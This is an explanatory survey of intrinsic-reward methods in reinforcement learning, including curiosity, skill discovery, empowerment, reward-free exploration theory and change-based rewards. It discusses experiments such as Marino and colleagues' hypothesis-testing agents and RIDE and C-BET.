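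With one coordinate and three neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the reward is log 1.2, or 0.18. With neighbours at distances of 2, 3 and 4 it is log 4, or 1.39. (All logarithms here are natural.)

The agent stores its experience and repeatedly samples from it. The encoder learns to place two altered copies of the same image close together and different images far apart. APT then computes the rewards and updates the actor and critic. The sum of the rewards over all points estimates the entropy of the visited states, which is highest when visits are spread evenly. At the optimum, a single policy covers the states as evenly as the environment allows. If it visits one region less often, that region takes up a smaller share of the stored experience, and the reward for visiting it rises again.

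The encoder determines what counts as even coverage. If its features include the lamp's state, each cell counts as two places, one lit and one dark, so even coverage requires the agent to spend half its time in the dark. Even coverage gives the doorway no special weight, although every route to the goal goes through it.

### Skills judged by their final state or at every step

Skill-discovery methods train one policy that takes an extra input, the skill number. A second network, the discriminator, tries to infer the skill from what the agent does, and the agent earns more when the discriminator succeeds. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), judge a skill by where it ends:

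1. Draw a skill z from a distribution p.
2. Follow that skill until it stops, in some state s_f.
3. Give the agent one reward, log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀), where q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the right skill and s₀ is the starting state.
4. Train the discriminator on the correct answer, and optionally make well-rewarded skills more likely.

In one experiment, an agent had 30 equally likely skills on a grid where random pushes sometimes moved it. It earned a reward of log 30, about 3.4, when the discriminator recognised its skill with certainty. The agent learned skills that ended in different parts of the grid. The reward is highest when the skills lead to as many reliably different end states as possible, regardless of the route to each.

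Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), use nearly the same formula but apply it to every state along the way:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

The agent draws one skill for each episode. DIAYN keeps all skills equally likely throughout training and adds a small bonus for random actions. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues show that on a simple grid, without the randomness bonus, an optimal set of skills divides the states evenly, and each skill visits its own states uniformly. With the bonus, shorter borders between skills are better, because a skill has to act less randomly near a border to avoid crossing it. Two skills in two connected rooms would therefore tend to take one room each.

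Suppose there are two skills and an episode lasts ten steps, the first four in a shared corridor. VIC gives each skill a reward of log 2, or 0.69, at the end, as long as the final states differ. DIAYN gives nothing in the corridor, where the discriminator does no better than chance, and then 0.69 at each of the remaining six steps, about 4.2 in total. Skills that separated after one step would receive about 6.2. Because it rewards every step, DIAYN favours skills that diverge early and stay apart. Skills can still share a corridor, as they did in one of the 2018 experiments, if separating later brings enough reward.

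A skill can also earn the full DIAYN reward by adopting a distinctive pose and holding it. VIC gives no extra reward for reaching the pose early, so it permits standing still without encouraging it. As with the light switch, this difference comes mainly from what the final reward ignores rather than from the delay itself.

In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) compared VIC and DIAYN using the same learning algorithm, 64 skills and three random seeds. In simulated robots, DIAYN learned faster, which they attribute to its denser reward, but was somewhat more likely to produce skills that moved to a fixed pose and stayed there. The range of behaviours was otherwise similar. Only the DIAYN agents received a bonus for random actions, so timing was not the only difference, and the researchers warn against treating the results as definitive. The original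 DIAYN experiments provide even less evidence about timing, because they compared DIAYN with VIC to test the effect of fixing the skill distribution. VIC, which learned its distribution, soon used only a handful of skills.

Achiam and colleagues also introduced VALOR, which scores the whole episode at the end. Its discriminator receives only the changes between 11 evenly spaced observations. It therefore cannot distinguish two skills that keep the agent still in different poses, while walking in a circle can count as a skill. A designer can thus discourage frozen poses by changing the discriminator's input.

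*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) reports worse results with DIAYN. On a simulated hopper, most of the 50 skills balanced in different ways. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, every skill held a static pose, sometimes lying on its back, even though the discriminator could tell the skills apart. Božić and colleagues point out that the hopper's episode ends when it falls, so skills that fall are hard to tell apart, whereas the half-cheetah can lie on the ground and keep collecting reward. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues had reported running, flipping and falling on the half-cheetah, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

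They also repeat an argument by Víctor Campos and colleagues that the formula discourages exploration. With 50 skills, a state that clearly belongs to one skill gives a reward of log 50, or about 3.9. In a state no skill has visited, an uninformed discriminator gives each skill a probability of 1/50, so the reward is log(1/50) + log 50 = 0. The agent therefore gets more reward by staying in states where the discriminator can already recognise its skill.

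*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) explains that distance-based rewards continue to grow after the skills become distinguishable. For example, the method in *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) drives each skill as far as possible from its starting state and penalises overlap with other skills. The choice of distance affects which skills the agent learns. With ordinary distance between states, a robot may learn to wave its arm instead of moving an object, because waving is an easier way to change the state.

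### Empowerment as the number of available futures

Empowerment, the agent's control over what happens next, has an exact definition for a horizon of n steps:

Eₙ(s) = the maximum, over ways of choosing n actions, of I(actions; state after n steps | s),

where I is mutual information, the amount that the actions reveal about the resulting state. Without randomness, this equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) compute this value for every state of a grid, then train an agent with the value of each state as its reward. The optimal policy goes to states with many possible futures and remains among them.

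In the two rooms, an agent facing a wall can turn left, turn right or stay as it is, so its one-step empowerment is log 3, or 1.10. Facing open floor, it can also step forward, and the value rises to log 4, or 1.39. Facing the wall-mounted switch, it can flip the switch instead of stepping forward, so the value is also log 4. One-step empowerment therefore rewards the agent for turning away from walls, but gives it no more reward for facing the switch than for facing empty floor.

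Over a few more steps, holding the key near the door becomes valuable because it gives access to the other room. But over a very long horizon, picking up the key reduces empowerment, because the agent can't put it back and so can no longer reach any state in which the key is on the floor. An agent that leaves the key alone keeps every state available, so long-horizon empowerment would reward it for never starting the task.

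Schneider and colleagues identify a different problem with long horizons. In their grid, the agent can get from almost any state to almost any other within 32 steps, so all states have nearly the same value and the reward provides little guidance. Their discounted version sums empowerment over horizons of different lengths, giving less weight to longer ones.

Under the n-step definition, the agent also commits to its actions in advance. Gregor and colleagues showed the drawback with a grid where the safe moves alternated in a chessboard pattern and the agent sometimes failed to move. An agent following a fixed list of actions soon lost track of its position and fell into a trap, so the open area had low empowerment. An agent that looked before each move could cross safely. VIC measures the control an agent has when it can respond to what it observes, and its average reward estimates the logarithm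 of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reliably produce.

### Rewards that disappear after the agent has learned

Most intrinsic rewards are non-stationary, meaning they change during training. Suppose three rooms in a row contain a light switch, a box and a lever, in that order. The agent always starts in the first room. Operating an unfamiliar object earns 10 points of curiosity reward, and the prediction network needs only one block of training to learn what that object does.

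| Training block | Reward for switch, box and lever at the start | Policy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | Flip the switch |
| 2 | 0, 10, 10 | Walk past the switch and push the box |
| 3 | 0, 0, 10 | Walk past the switch and the box and pull the lever |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | No preference |

In block 2, flipping the switch brings no reward and delays the reward for the box, so training removes the habit. The same happens to pushing the box in block 3. If pretraining stops there, the agent has an advantage on a task that needs the lever, but has to relearn how to flip the switch and push the box. After block 4, it may also have forgotten how to use the lever, because no reward maintains that behaviour and further updates can change it arbitrarily.

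Achiam and colleagues call this knowledge fade. They point out that a behaviour survives if it also earns task reward or lies on the way to the next novelty, which is why walking between rooms survives in the example. Burda and colleagues saw a similar effect in Montezuma's Revenge with agents that received only the RND reward. The agents scored best when they interacted with objects, but they stopped once this became repetitive, so their game scores were not consistently high.

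One remedy is to save copies of the policy during training. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) found that behaviours kept appearing and disappearing as the curiosity reward shifted, and that reusing saved policies helped on transfer tasks. In the three rooms, copies saved at the ends of blocks 1, 2 and 3 would preserve all three behaviours. Skill discovery keeps several behaviours by design, since each skill number has its own behaviour.

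During training, APT's reward falls where visits accumulate and rises again where they become relatively rare. DIAYN's reward for a recognisable state rises from zero as the discriminator learns, which encourages the agent to repeat a behaviour instead of moving on to a new one. Empowerment does not change if Schneider and colleagues' method computes it from the environment's true transition probabilities.

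Because of these changes, a curiosity reward's value can depend on when it is computed. A reward given immediately reflects what the networks have learned so far. If the agent receives it at the end of the episode instead, the designer has to decide whether to store each step's original value or recompute it with the updated networks. Recomputing could erase the bonus for an object that was new at the start of the episode but familiar by the end.

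### When exploration without a reward is enough

In a finite environment, an agent can collect enough experience to plan for any reward function it is given later. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* for environments with S states, A actions, episodes of exactly H steps, and task rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one designed to be difficult, and must find a policy within ε of the best possible return without acting in the environment again.

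Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each time step, create a practice task that gives 1 point for being in that state at that step and nothing otherwise. Use an existing exploration algorithm to learn policies for it.
2. Change those policies so that they choose at random among all actions once they reach their target.
3. Repeatedly pick one of the policies at random, run it for an episode, and save what happens.
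4. Use the saved data to estimate the probability of each transition.
5. When a task reward arrives, compute a good policy from those estimates.

Some states are so hard to reach that they hardly affect any policy's return, so the algorithm can ignore them. For every other state, the data include each action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could take it there. With 100 states (S), 5 actions (A) and 20 steps per episode (H), that fraction is 1 in 20,000. This guarantees that, with enough episodes, the data will cover every action in those states.

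Jin and colleagues prove that the number of exploratory episodes is, with high probability, at most of order

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε,

leaving out logarithmic factors. They also prove that in some environments no algorithm can need fewer than about S²AH²/ε². For a single reward known in advance, the corresponding figure is SAH²/ε². In the example with 100 states, and with a permitted shortfall of 1 point out of 20, these formulas give about 20 million episodes without a reward and 200,000 with one. Preparing for every task thus costs roughly as much as learning 100 tasks separately, though after that the agent needs no more experience for any of them.

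How much extra experience an agent needs to explore without a task reward depends on how the environment is modeled. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extended reward-free exploration to environments whose transitions and rewards are linear in a set of known features. Its agent explores with a reward for uncertainty about those features. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) showed that, in the worst case for this class, exploring without a task reward takes no more experience than exploring with one.

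These theorems support coverage as a goal but do not apply directly to APT. Jin and colleagues note that a policy that exactly maximizes entropy over states would collect similarly useful data. APT only approximates that entropy, using features that change during training, so it does not guarantee that the agent will reach every important state.

### When a set of skills is the best starting point

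Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, study what skill discovery prepares an agent to do. They represent a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted. With three states, a policy that always stays in the first is the point (1, 0, 0), and one that divides its time evenly is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner.

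Skill discovery finds some of those corners. The mutual information between skills and states equals the average distance of the skills from their combined average. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Maximising mutual information therefore selects skills far from the average, all equally far from it. There can be at most as many different skills as states, except in special cases where too many corners lie at the same distance.

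The polytope can have many more corners than that, up to A to the power of S. With 5 actions and 10 states, there can be nearly 10 million corners but only 10 skills. Each skill is the best policy for some task, but most tasks may have no matching skill, however many skill numbers the designer provides. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He and colleagues have since found a way to discover corners by repeatedly applying a distance-based skill objective.

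Although the skills don't cover every task, their average is a good place to start. Let ρ be the distribution of states before the agent sees the task reward, and ρ* the distribution after it adapts. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine assume that the agent chooses ρ* to minimise

(best possible return − return of ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

The difference in returns is the agent's regret, and the KL term penalises moving away from its starting distribution. They prove that the starting distribution with the smallest worst-case total of these two terms is the average over the skills that maximise mutual information. The agent produces this distribution by picking a skill at random, using the probabilities assigned in training, and running it.

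In the three-room example, ignoring walking time, three skills that each stay in a different room spend an average of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) of their time in the rooms. The penalty for moving from that average to any single room is log 3, or 1.10. A curiosity-trained policy that ends with 98% of its time in the third room and 1% in each of the others would have a much smaller penalty for a task in the third room, but a penalty of log 100, or 4.6, for a task in the first. The skills give the better guarantee because the theorem covers only the worst case. If nearly all later tasks involved the third room, the curiosity-trained policy would be more useful.

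The theorem assumes a very powerful form of adaptation, in which the agent moves directly from one distribution of states to another without having to collect data or work out how each network weight affects its behaviour. The proof also gives every skill its own parameters, whereas DIAYN uses one network for all of them. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine describe the model as somewhat unrealistic. The result also doesn't cover the usual practice with DIAYN, which is to choose the skill that scores highest on the new task and fine-tune it, because adaptation then starts from one corner instead of the average.

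### Data, models and policies

Jin and colleagues' guarantee is about data, while the geometry result is about a mixture of policies. In the three-room example, the stored experience includes the switch, the box and the lever, even though the final policy uses only the lever. A planner using that experience could therefore solve tasks that the policy cannot. A policy may also push the box reliably even when its stored experience contains no data on the switch.

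Jin and colleagues' method uses its data to build a model, which is a network or table that predicts the effects of actions. Their proof limits how far the model's errors can affect the final policy. A neural network trained on whatever a curious agent happened to do has no such limit, and it may also lack information that a task requires. For example, if ICM's encoder leaves out the moving shadow, its forward model cannot help with a task that rewards standing in the shade.

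The methods leave different things behind, apart from the stored experience that all of them can save:

| Method | Model of what actions do | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | Predicts the next features | One policy, shaped by the most recent surprises |
| RND | None, because the predictor does not use actions | One policy, shaped by the most recent novelty |
| Disagreement | Several models that predict the next features | One policy, shaped by the most recent uncertainty |
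| APT | None | One policy that spreads its visits |
| VIC and DIAYN | None, although the discriminator links states to skills | One behaviour for each skill number |
| Empowerment, as Schneider and colleagues compute it | Needs transition probabilities before training | One policy that seeks states with many futures |

If an agent has accurate transition probabilities, as in the empowerment experiment, it can plan for a new reward without any pretrained policy. Pretraining could still speed up learning for an algorithm that does not plan.

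*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the encoder trained by CSF, a skill-discovery method, can recover the underlying state of simulated robots up to a linear transformation, so a weighted sum of its features can reproduce quantities such as a joint's position. The agent must still learn how to use this information. The paper also argues that maximally random policies are bad for recovering the state, because skills that choose every action with equal probability all behave alike.

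URLB discards the stored experience that the reward-free theorem depends on before fine-tuning. It also fine-tunes briefly with ordinary network updates, which is very different from the idealised adaptation in the geometry theorem. Neither theorem therefore predicts which intrinsic reward will do best on URLB. A method could explore thoroughly and still score poorly because its final policy is a bad starting point for fine-tuning, even though the data it collected might have been enough for a planner to solve every task.

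## A controlled experiment that varied both choices: pretraining agents to test hypotheses

In 2020 Marino and colleagues ran a two-by-two comparison that varied which object changes earned reward in pretraining and when the agent received it. All the agents then moved on to the same later task, so the experiment measured what carried over from pretraining, which the theorems don't cover. The networks and worlds were tiny by today's standards, and the comparison was only a side check on a method the team had designed.

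### Judging a claim by acting on it

The agent reads a sentence about how its world works, acts for a while and then answers true or false. Its only rewards are 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The rules change between episodes, so the agent can't memorise the answers. For example, crafting with a stick might produce a torch in one world and a pickaxe in the next. Marino and colleagues took the idea from research on infants, who seem to learn about objects by forming guesses and testing them in play.

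| World | What the agent can do | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| ColorSwitch | Flip coloured switches, one of which opens a door when it is in the right position | The door is open if the blue switch is on |
| Pushblock | Push a block, which opens a door when it is on a particular side of the grid | The door is open if the block is on the left |
| Crafting | Pick up items and use them at a crafting table | Crafting at the table with a stick makes a torch |
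| Cartpole | Move a cart left or right to balance a pole, through coloured zones that may change gravity or add wind | Gravity is stronger in the red zone |

The first three environments are five-by-five gridworlds. To set up an episode, a program writes one true claim and one false claim, derives the rules from the true one, and places every object that either claim mentions. It then chooses at random which claim to show the agent. Half of the claims shown are therefore true, and the agent can't tell from the objects whether a claim is true.

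The basic claims have up to three parts: a pre-condition (having a stick at the crafting table), an action (crafting) and a post-condition (a torch appears). In the other three worlds the action part is empty, because the agent can test a claim just by putting the switch, block or cart in the right place. Marino and colleagues also wrote claims that don't follow this pattern. Some only reword it, while others negate a condition, leave out part of a recipe, or state that two things are independent.

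### Two networks that depend on each other

Each agent has two networks. The policy moves the agent and decides when to stop. The predictor then takes the claim and the last five observations and gives the answer. It learns directly from the correct answers, which should be easier than learning from reward. Even so, agents trained from scratch did no better than chance in the three gridworlds. In Cartpole they reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 90% for the pretrained agents.

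An untrained policy hardly ever carries out the relevant test, so the predictor sees observations that have nothing to do with the claim and can only guess. While it guesses, the average reward is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0,

whatever the agent did beforehand. The policy therefore has no reason to prefer a useful test to wandering around. In DoorKey, an unskilled agent gets almost no reward at all. Here the agent gets 1 or −1 every time it answers, but the difference is pure luck.

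Marino and colleagues confirmed this explanation in Crafting by replacing one network at a time with an oracle, a perfect substitute, which made the other network's task fairly easy. The oracle predictor gave the right answer whenever the last few frames contained enough evidence, and a policy trained with it quickly learned to collect that evidence. The oracle policy always produced conclusive observations, and a predictor trained on them quickly learned to interpret them.

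The test with the oracle predictor also gives evidence about reward timing. The policy in that test had no pretraining, yet it learned from a single reward at the end of each episode. So a late reward was not a major obstacle in Crafting, as long as it depended on what the agent had done.

### A reward for carrying out the test

The pretraining method of Marino and colleagues gets around the problem by rewarding the policy for changing whatever the claim describes. It has two possible payments, both of which arrive when the agent takes the stop action:

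- 10 points if the pre-condition became true or false within the last 5 steps
- 10 points if both the pre-condition and the post-condition did so within the last 5 steps

Suppose the claim is that crafting with a stick makes a torch. An agent that picks up the stick, walks to the table, crafts and stops gets 20 points if the claim is true. If the claim is false, no torch appears, and making one from the correct item usually takes more than five steps, so the agent gets only the first 10 points. An agent that always carried out the test would average about 15 points, roughly where the pretraining reward levelled off. In ColorSwitch, the first reward alone gave better results, and the agents learned to collect it almost every time.

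The five-step limit matters because the predictor receives only the last five observations. If an agent flips the right switch and then walks around for ten steps, those observations no longer include the evidence when it answers.

The agent can earn this reward without judging the claim, although it usually gets the second part only when the claim is true. The reward isn't intrinsic, because a program has to split the claim into its conditions and check them against the state of the world. The designers gave the agent a lot of information about the later task.

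Training then went through three stages:

1. Pretrain the policy on basic claims, using the reward above.
2. Train the predictor on the same claims with the task reward. Either freeze the policy or fine-tune it at the same time. Drop any run with an accuracy below 90%.
3. Continue on an even mix of basic claims and claims in other forms.

### Accuracy with frozen and fine-tuned policies

| World | Policy | Overall | Basic claims | Other claims |
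|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorSwitch | Frozen | 86.6% | 91.1% | 82.1% |
| ColorSwitch | Fine-tuned | 77.5% | 79.7% | 75.4% |
| Pushblock | Frozen | 86.9% | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| Pushblock | Fine-tuned | 85.6% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| Crafting | Frozen | 77.3% | 92.8% | 61.8% |
| Crafting | Fine-tuned | 90.7% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Cartpole | Frozen | 84.2% | 92.0% | 76.3% |
| Cartpole | Fine-tuned | 92.5% | 93.4% | 91.6% |

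A frozen policy receives no task reward, so its behaviour comes entirely from pretraining. In ColorSwitch and Pushblock, that behaviour was good enough for nearly every kind of claim. In Crafting and Cartpole, it was much less useful for claims outside the basic form, and fine-tuning raised accuracy on those claims by 21 and 15 points respectively.

Crafting was difficult partly because of the wording of the claims. One template writes the recipe as a sum: a stick plus the table plus crafting equals a torch. The test is the same as for a basic claim, yet agents with a frozen policy got only 49% right, and fine-tuning raised this to 60%. On a template worded as an instruction for making the torch, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55% to 92%. The frozen policy could apparently carry out the test but often failed to do so when the wording was unfamiliar.

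Fine-tuning lowered performance on ColorSwitch by 9 points. Marino and colleagues attribute this to training the policy and the predictor at the same time. When the policy gets slightly worse, the predictor receives poorer observations and makes more mistakes, which makes the policy's reward less reliable. The learning curve dips after about 15 million steps and never fully recovers. Some runs avoided most of this decline, and the best fine-tuned run reached 83.5%, compared with 90.5% for the best run with a frozen policy.

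Agents generally did better on true claims than on false ones. In Pushblock, agents with a frozen policy were right on 97% of the true claims and 76% of the false ones. Acting on a true claim opens the door, whereas the predictor has to detect a false claim from the absence of any change. The block can also get stuck against a wall, which makes some tests impossible. The agent then tries other positions and answers "true" if the door stays shut. This strategy works more often than not, but it always fails when the claim is false.

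### Four simpler rewards

For the comparison, Marino and colleagues replaced their pretraining reward with a reward for changing items. An item is any object other than the agent, such as a switch, a block or a piece of wood. They kept the networks and training settings the same, used only the three gridworlds, and trained with 25 random seeds.

| What earns reward | Reward at once | Reward at the stop action |
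|---|---|---|
| Changing any item | 1 point per change (5 in Crafting) | 10 points if an item changed in the last few frames |
| Changing an item that the claim names | 1 point per change (5 in Crafting) | 10 points if a named item changed in the last few frames |

For example, in a ColorSwitch episode with a claim about the blue switch, the agent might flip the blue switch at step 3, flip the green one at steps 11 and 12, and stop at step 13. If changes to any item count, the immediate reward is 3 points and the late reward is 10. If only changes to items named in the claim count, the immediate reward is 1 point and the late reward is zero, because the blue switch changed too early.

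In Crafting, pretraining with an immediate reward worked about as well as the method of Marino and colleagues. But all four variants did worse than that method when averaged over the three gridworlds, so the immediate reward must have done worse on average across ColorSwitch and Pushblock.

Marino and colleagues attribute the Crafting result to the pretraining reward, which was given for changing items. Picking up an item and crafting with it both bring immediate reward, and both are steps in testing a recipe, so the agent practises most of the later task during pretraining.

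The same explanation fits Pushblock, where changing an item can be much easier than testing a claim. The table compares the reward for named items with the one Marino and colleagues designed.

| World | Cheapest way to change a named item | What their own reward requires |
|---|---|---|
| ColorSwitch | Flip the named switch | Flip the named switch |
| Pushblock | Push the block one cell in any direction | Move the block into or out of the named area, and for the second payment also change the door |
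| Crafting | Pick up a named item | Have the named item at the table, and for the second payment also make the named product |

A single push may leave the block outside the area named in the claim, in which case the agent has not tested the claim. Picking up a stick, by comparison, is at least a necessary first step toward making a torch.

ColorSwitch fits less well. Flipping the blue switch always changes whether "the blue switch is on" is true, so a late reward for changing the named switch is practically the same as the main method's reward. The door could make a difference if it counts as an item, since the agent could then also earn reward by opening it with another switch. But that would usually be informative too, because if the green switch opens the door, a claim that the blue one does must be false. A large gap between these two rewards in ColorSwitch would more likely come from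 variation between runs than from the content of the reward.

### Why late payment alone cannot explain the failures

Late reward alone does not explain why the two late variants failed. The successful method also gives reward only at the stop action, and its agents learned to collect nearly all the reward available to them. An untrained agent could find the 10 points by accident, because they came after a short sequence of actions in a grid of 25 cells. A late reward in a large world might be much harder to find.

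The late rewards also have a practical advantage for this task, because they teach the agent to stop soon after changing something, which the predictor also requires. An immediate reward does not reward stopping, so in ColorSwitch it encourages endless flipping, as in the switch example from the theory of timing.

A habit of flipping the named switch could help, because whenever the agent stopped, its last five observations would include a flip that the predictor could use. But pretraining has discouraged the agent from stopping, and it gets no task reward until it does.

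Crafting may have avoided this problem because the agent can pick up items but has no obvious way to put them down. It eventually runs out of new changes to make, and continuing the episode earns no more reward. That would help explain why immediate reward did well there, though the experiment did not test this.

A later experiment with Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, had a similar result. The agents in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) normally received an intrinsic reward that shrank as each goal became familiar. When the reward stayed constant, they performed slightly better early in training and much worse later. The paper attributes the decline to agents repeating simple tasks. These agents also received the task reward, so the result concerns exploration during a task, but it fits what one would expect from a dense reward that never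 shrinks.

Even so, the four variants do not isolate the effect of timing, because the immediate and late versions also differed in the size and number of rewards. The immediate versions gave 1 or 5 points for every change, while the late versions gave 10 points once, however many changes the agent had made. A cleaner test would add up the immediate rewards and give the same total at the end.

The statistics also make the variants hard to rank. Marino and colleagues show the best run for each variant but the average for their own method. This favours the variants, which would make the main method's lead more convincing, but the average comes from runs that had already passed the 90% cutoff, which favours the main method. Best runs are also unreliable for comparing the variants with one another, because one lucky run could change the order. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation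 of 5 points, the best of 25 would typically be about 10 points above the mean.

The pretraining objectives also differed in difficulty. An agent can earn the reward for changing any item by pushing whatever is nearest, without reading the claim, but to earn the main method's reward it must connect words such as "stick" with objects in the grid. The main method's advantage could come from this language practice, from the closer match to the test, or from both. Because all four variants reward change, the experiment does not test curiosity, coverage or skill discovery, or methods such as C-BET that give more reward for rarer changes.

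### Similar experiments up to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the four-way comparison. GX-Chen, Lin and Samiei later took up the broader aim of building agents that work like scientists. In *Testing causal hypotheses through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, they propose building these agents with hierarchical reinforcement learning and expressing hypotheses as structural causal models, which specify what affects what. Their agents would also generate hypotheses, whereas those of Marino and colleagues only checked claims that a program gave them.

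The closest similar ablation, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), came six years after the original. It separately varied how often agents received reward and what the reward was for. It had no pretraining phase, and every agent received the task reward throughout.

In one task, MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. Every step off the path sends it back, so it has to discover the route by trial and error and remember it. The basic reward is 1 point for success. One dense version adds 0.1 points for each step of real progress. Another gives a bonus about as often, but only about 0.0008 points each time, for going back to tiles the agent already knows. Even collecting this bonus forever would be worth less than 0.16 points, so reaching the goal is still the best policy.

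The table gives success rates for five types of memory network without an exploration bonus, averaged over ten seeds.

| Memory network | Success only | Plus reward for progress | Plus reward for known tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 31% | 3% |
| LSTM | 14% | 26% | 6% |
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 7% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 67% | 2% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 44% | 2% |

Every network did better with a dense reward for progress and worse with a dense reward for an irrelevant habit. The two rewards also differed in size by a factor of 128, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what was rewarded. But a larger reward for known tiles would hardly have helped the agents find the path. The bonus distracted them even though it was small and left the best policy unchanged.

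Adding an intrinsic reward for unfamiliar observations alongside the distracting reward recovered much of the lost performance, raising RetNet to 55% and GatedDeltaNet to 62%. But when the agents already had a reward for progress, adding the same intrinsic reward lowered RetNet from 75% to 61%.

Another of their tasks isolates the effect of reward timing, which the 2020 experiment did not. The agent sees ten symbols and has to reproduce them in reverse order, and the episode ends at its first mistake. One version gives a tenth of a point for each correct symbol as the agent produces it, and the other gives the same total at the end. GRU networks succeeded 91% of the time with immediate reward and 90% with late reward, and LSTM networks succeeded 91% of the time with either. GatedDeltaNet scored 35% and 33%, and the remaining networks almost never succeeded with either. Timing made almost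 no difference here, but the wait was only a few steps and the agent had nothing to explore.

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) also studied when an agent should stop and answer, but in larger models. They trained three vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to gather evidence in simulated worlds. In one task, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups until it is ready to name the right one. Before this training, the models often answered too early, even after writing that several answers were still possible.

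Rewarding the final answer did not fix this. Across three models and three benchmarks, it lowered average accuracy by 1 point with one standard algorithm and by 5 points with another. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, a milder form of the problem that kept the 2020 agents at chance-level performance.

Sin and colleagues instead used the simulator's information about the world to work out, at every turn, which answers were still consistent with the evidence. They compared the agent's action with what a well-informed teacher would do. When two cups are still possible, lifting one of them scores about 0 and naming one scores about −7, even if the guess is right. This reward raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17 points on average. Like the pretraining reward of Marino and colleagues, it relies on information that an intrinsic reward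 could not use.

One of their ablations kept the reward at every turn but gave it for writing down the correct set of possible answers, whatever the agent did next. Rewarding this belief did not teach the agent to act on it. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, its level before training, on one benchmark and fell on the other two, from 18% to 15% and from 34% to 20%.

Agents trained with the successful reward improved because they looked for longer before answering. Their individual steps were about as informative as before training, and their answers were no more accurate for a given amount of evidence.

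## Transfer experiments: rewarding rare changes to the environment

In the versions with immediate reward, Marino and colleagues gave the same reward for every change to an item, so the tenth flip of a switch was rewarded as much as the first. Other methods give larger rewards for rare changes. In the two-room example, an untrained agent turns and steps forward thousands of times but hardly ever opens the door, because it needs the key first. Rare changes often depend on earlier steps in this way, so an agent that learns to cause them may pick up abilities that many tasks require.

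### RIDE and the size of a change

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for its impact on the world. They use the same kind of encoder as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), but instead of the prediction error they reward the distance between the features before and after a step:

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state during the current episode. If opening a door moves the features by 2 units, the agent earns 2 the first time. If it keeps closing and reopening the door, it earns only 1 on its fourth visit to the same open-door state.

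Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained an agent without the division. In a maze of twelve rooms, it went back and forth between two states whose features were far apart, and visited at most 10 different states per episode, compared with about 100 for an agent with the full reward. An agent given a bonus based only on the visit count solved none of the tasks in this test, so the agent needed both parts of the reward.

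After training, they also measured the average reward for each type of action in a maze of seven rooms. The table includes ICM and Random Network Distillation (RND) for comparison.

| Intrinsic reward | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

RIDE paid nearly seven times as much for opening a door as for turning, while ICM and RND hardly distinguished between actions.

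Most of these agents also received a task reward, but Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained some for 50 million frames without one. When the layout of a ten-room maze changed every episode, RIDE agents explored all ten rooms. Agents with a visit-count reward reached the fourth room, RND agents the third and ICM agents the second. In a maze that stayed the same, the gap was much smaller, and the count and RND agents reached the ninth room. Rewarding novelty gives the agent little guidance when almost every state is new, because it gets a similar reward wherever it goes. The experiment did not test whether these agents would learn a later task faster.

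### C-BET and the rarity of a change

In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) built a two-phase procedure around rare changes. They argue that some parts of the world are interesting to any agent, whatever it has already seen. Their example is a doorbell, which people still feel drawn to press after pressing hundreds of others. An agent that only counts visits would stop seeking out doorbells once they became familiar, even in new buildings.

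Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), counts both states and changes:

r = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) is the number of times the agent has reached the new state, and N(c) is the number of times it has produced the change c. When the agent picks up a key for the first time, both counts are 1 and the reward is 1/2. If it then steps into a cell for the 200th time, causing a change it has now produced 300 times, the reward is 1/500. The agent would need 250 such steps to match the reward for the key. Walking into a wall produces "no change", which also soon has a high count.

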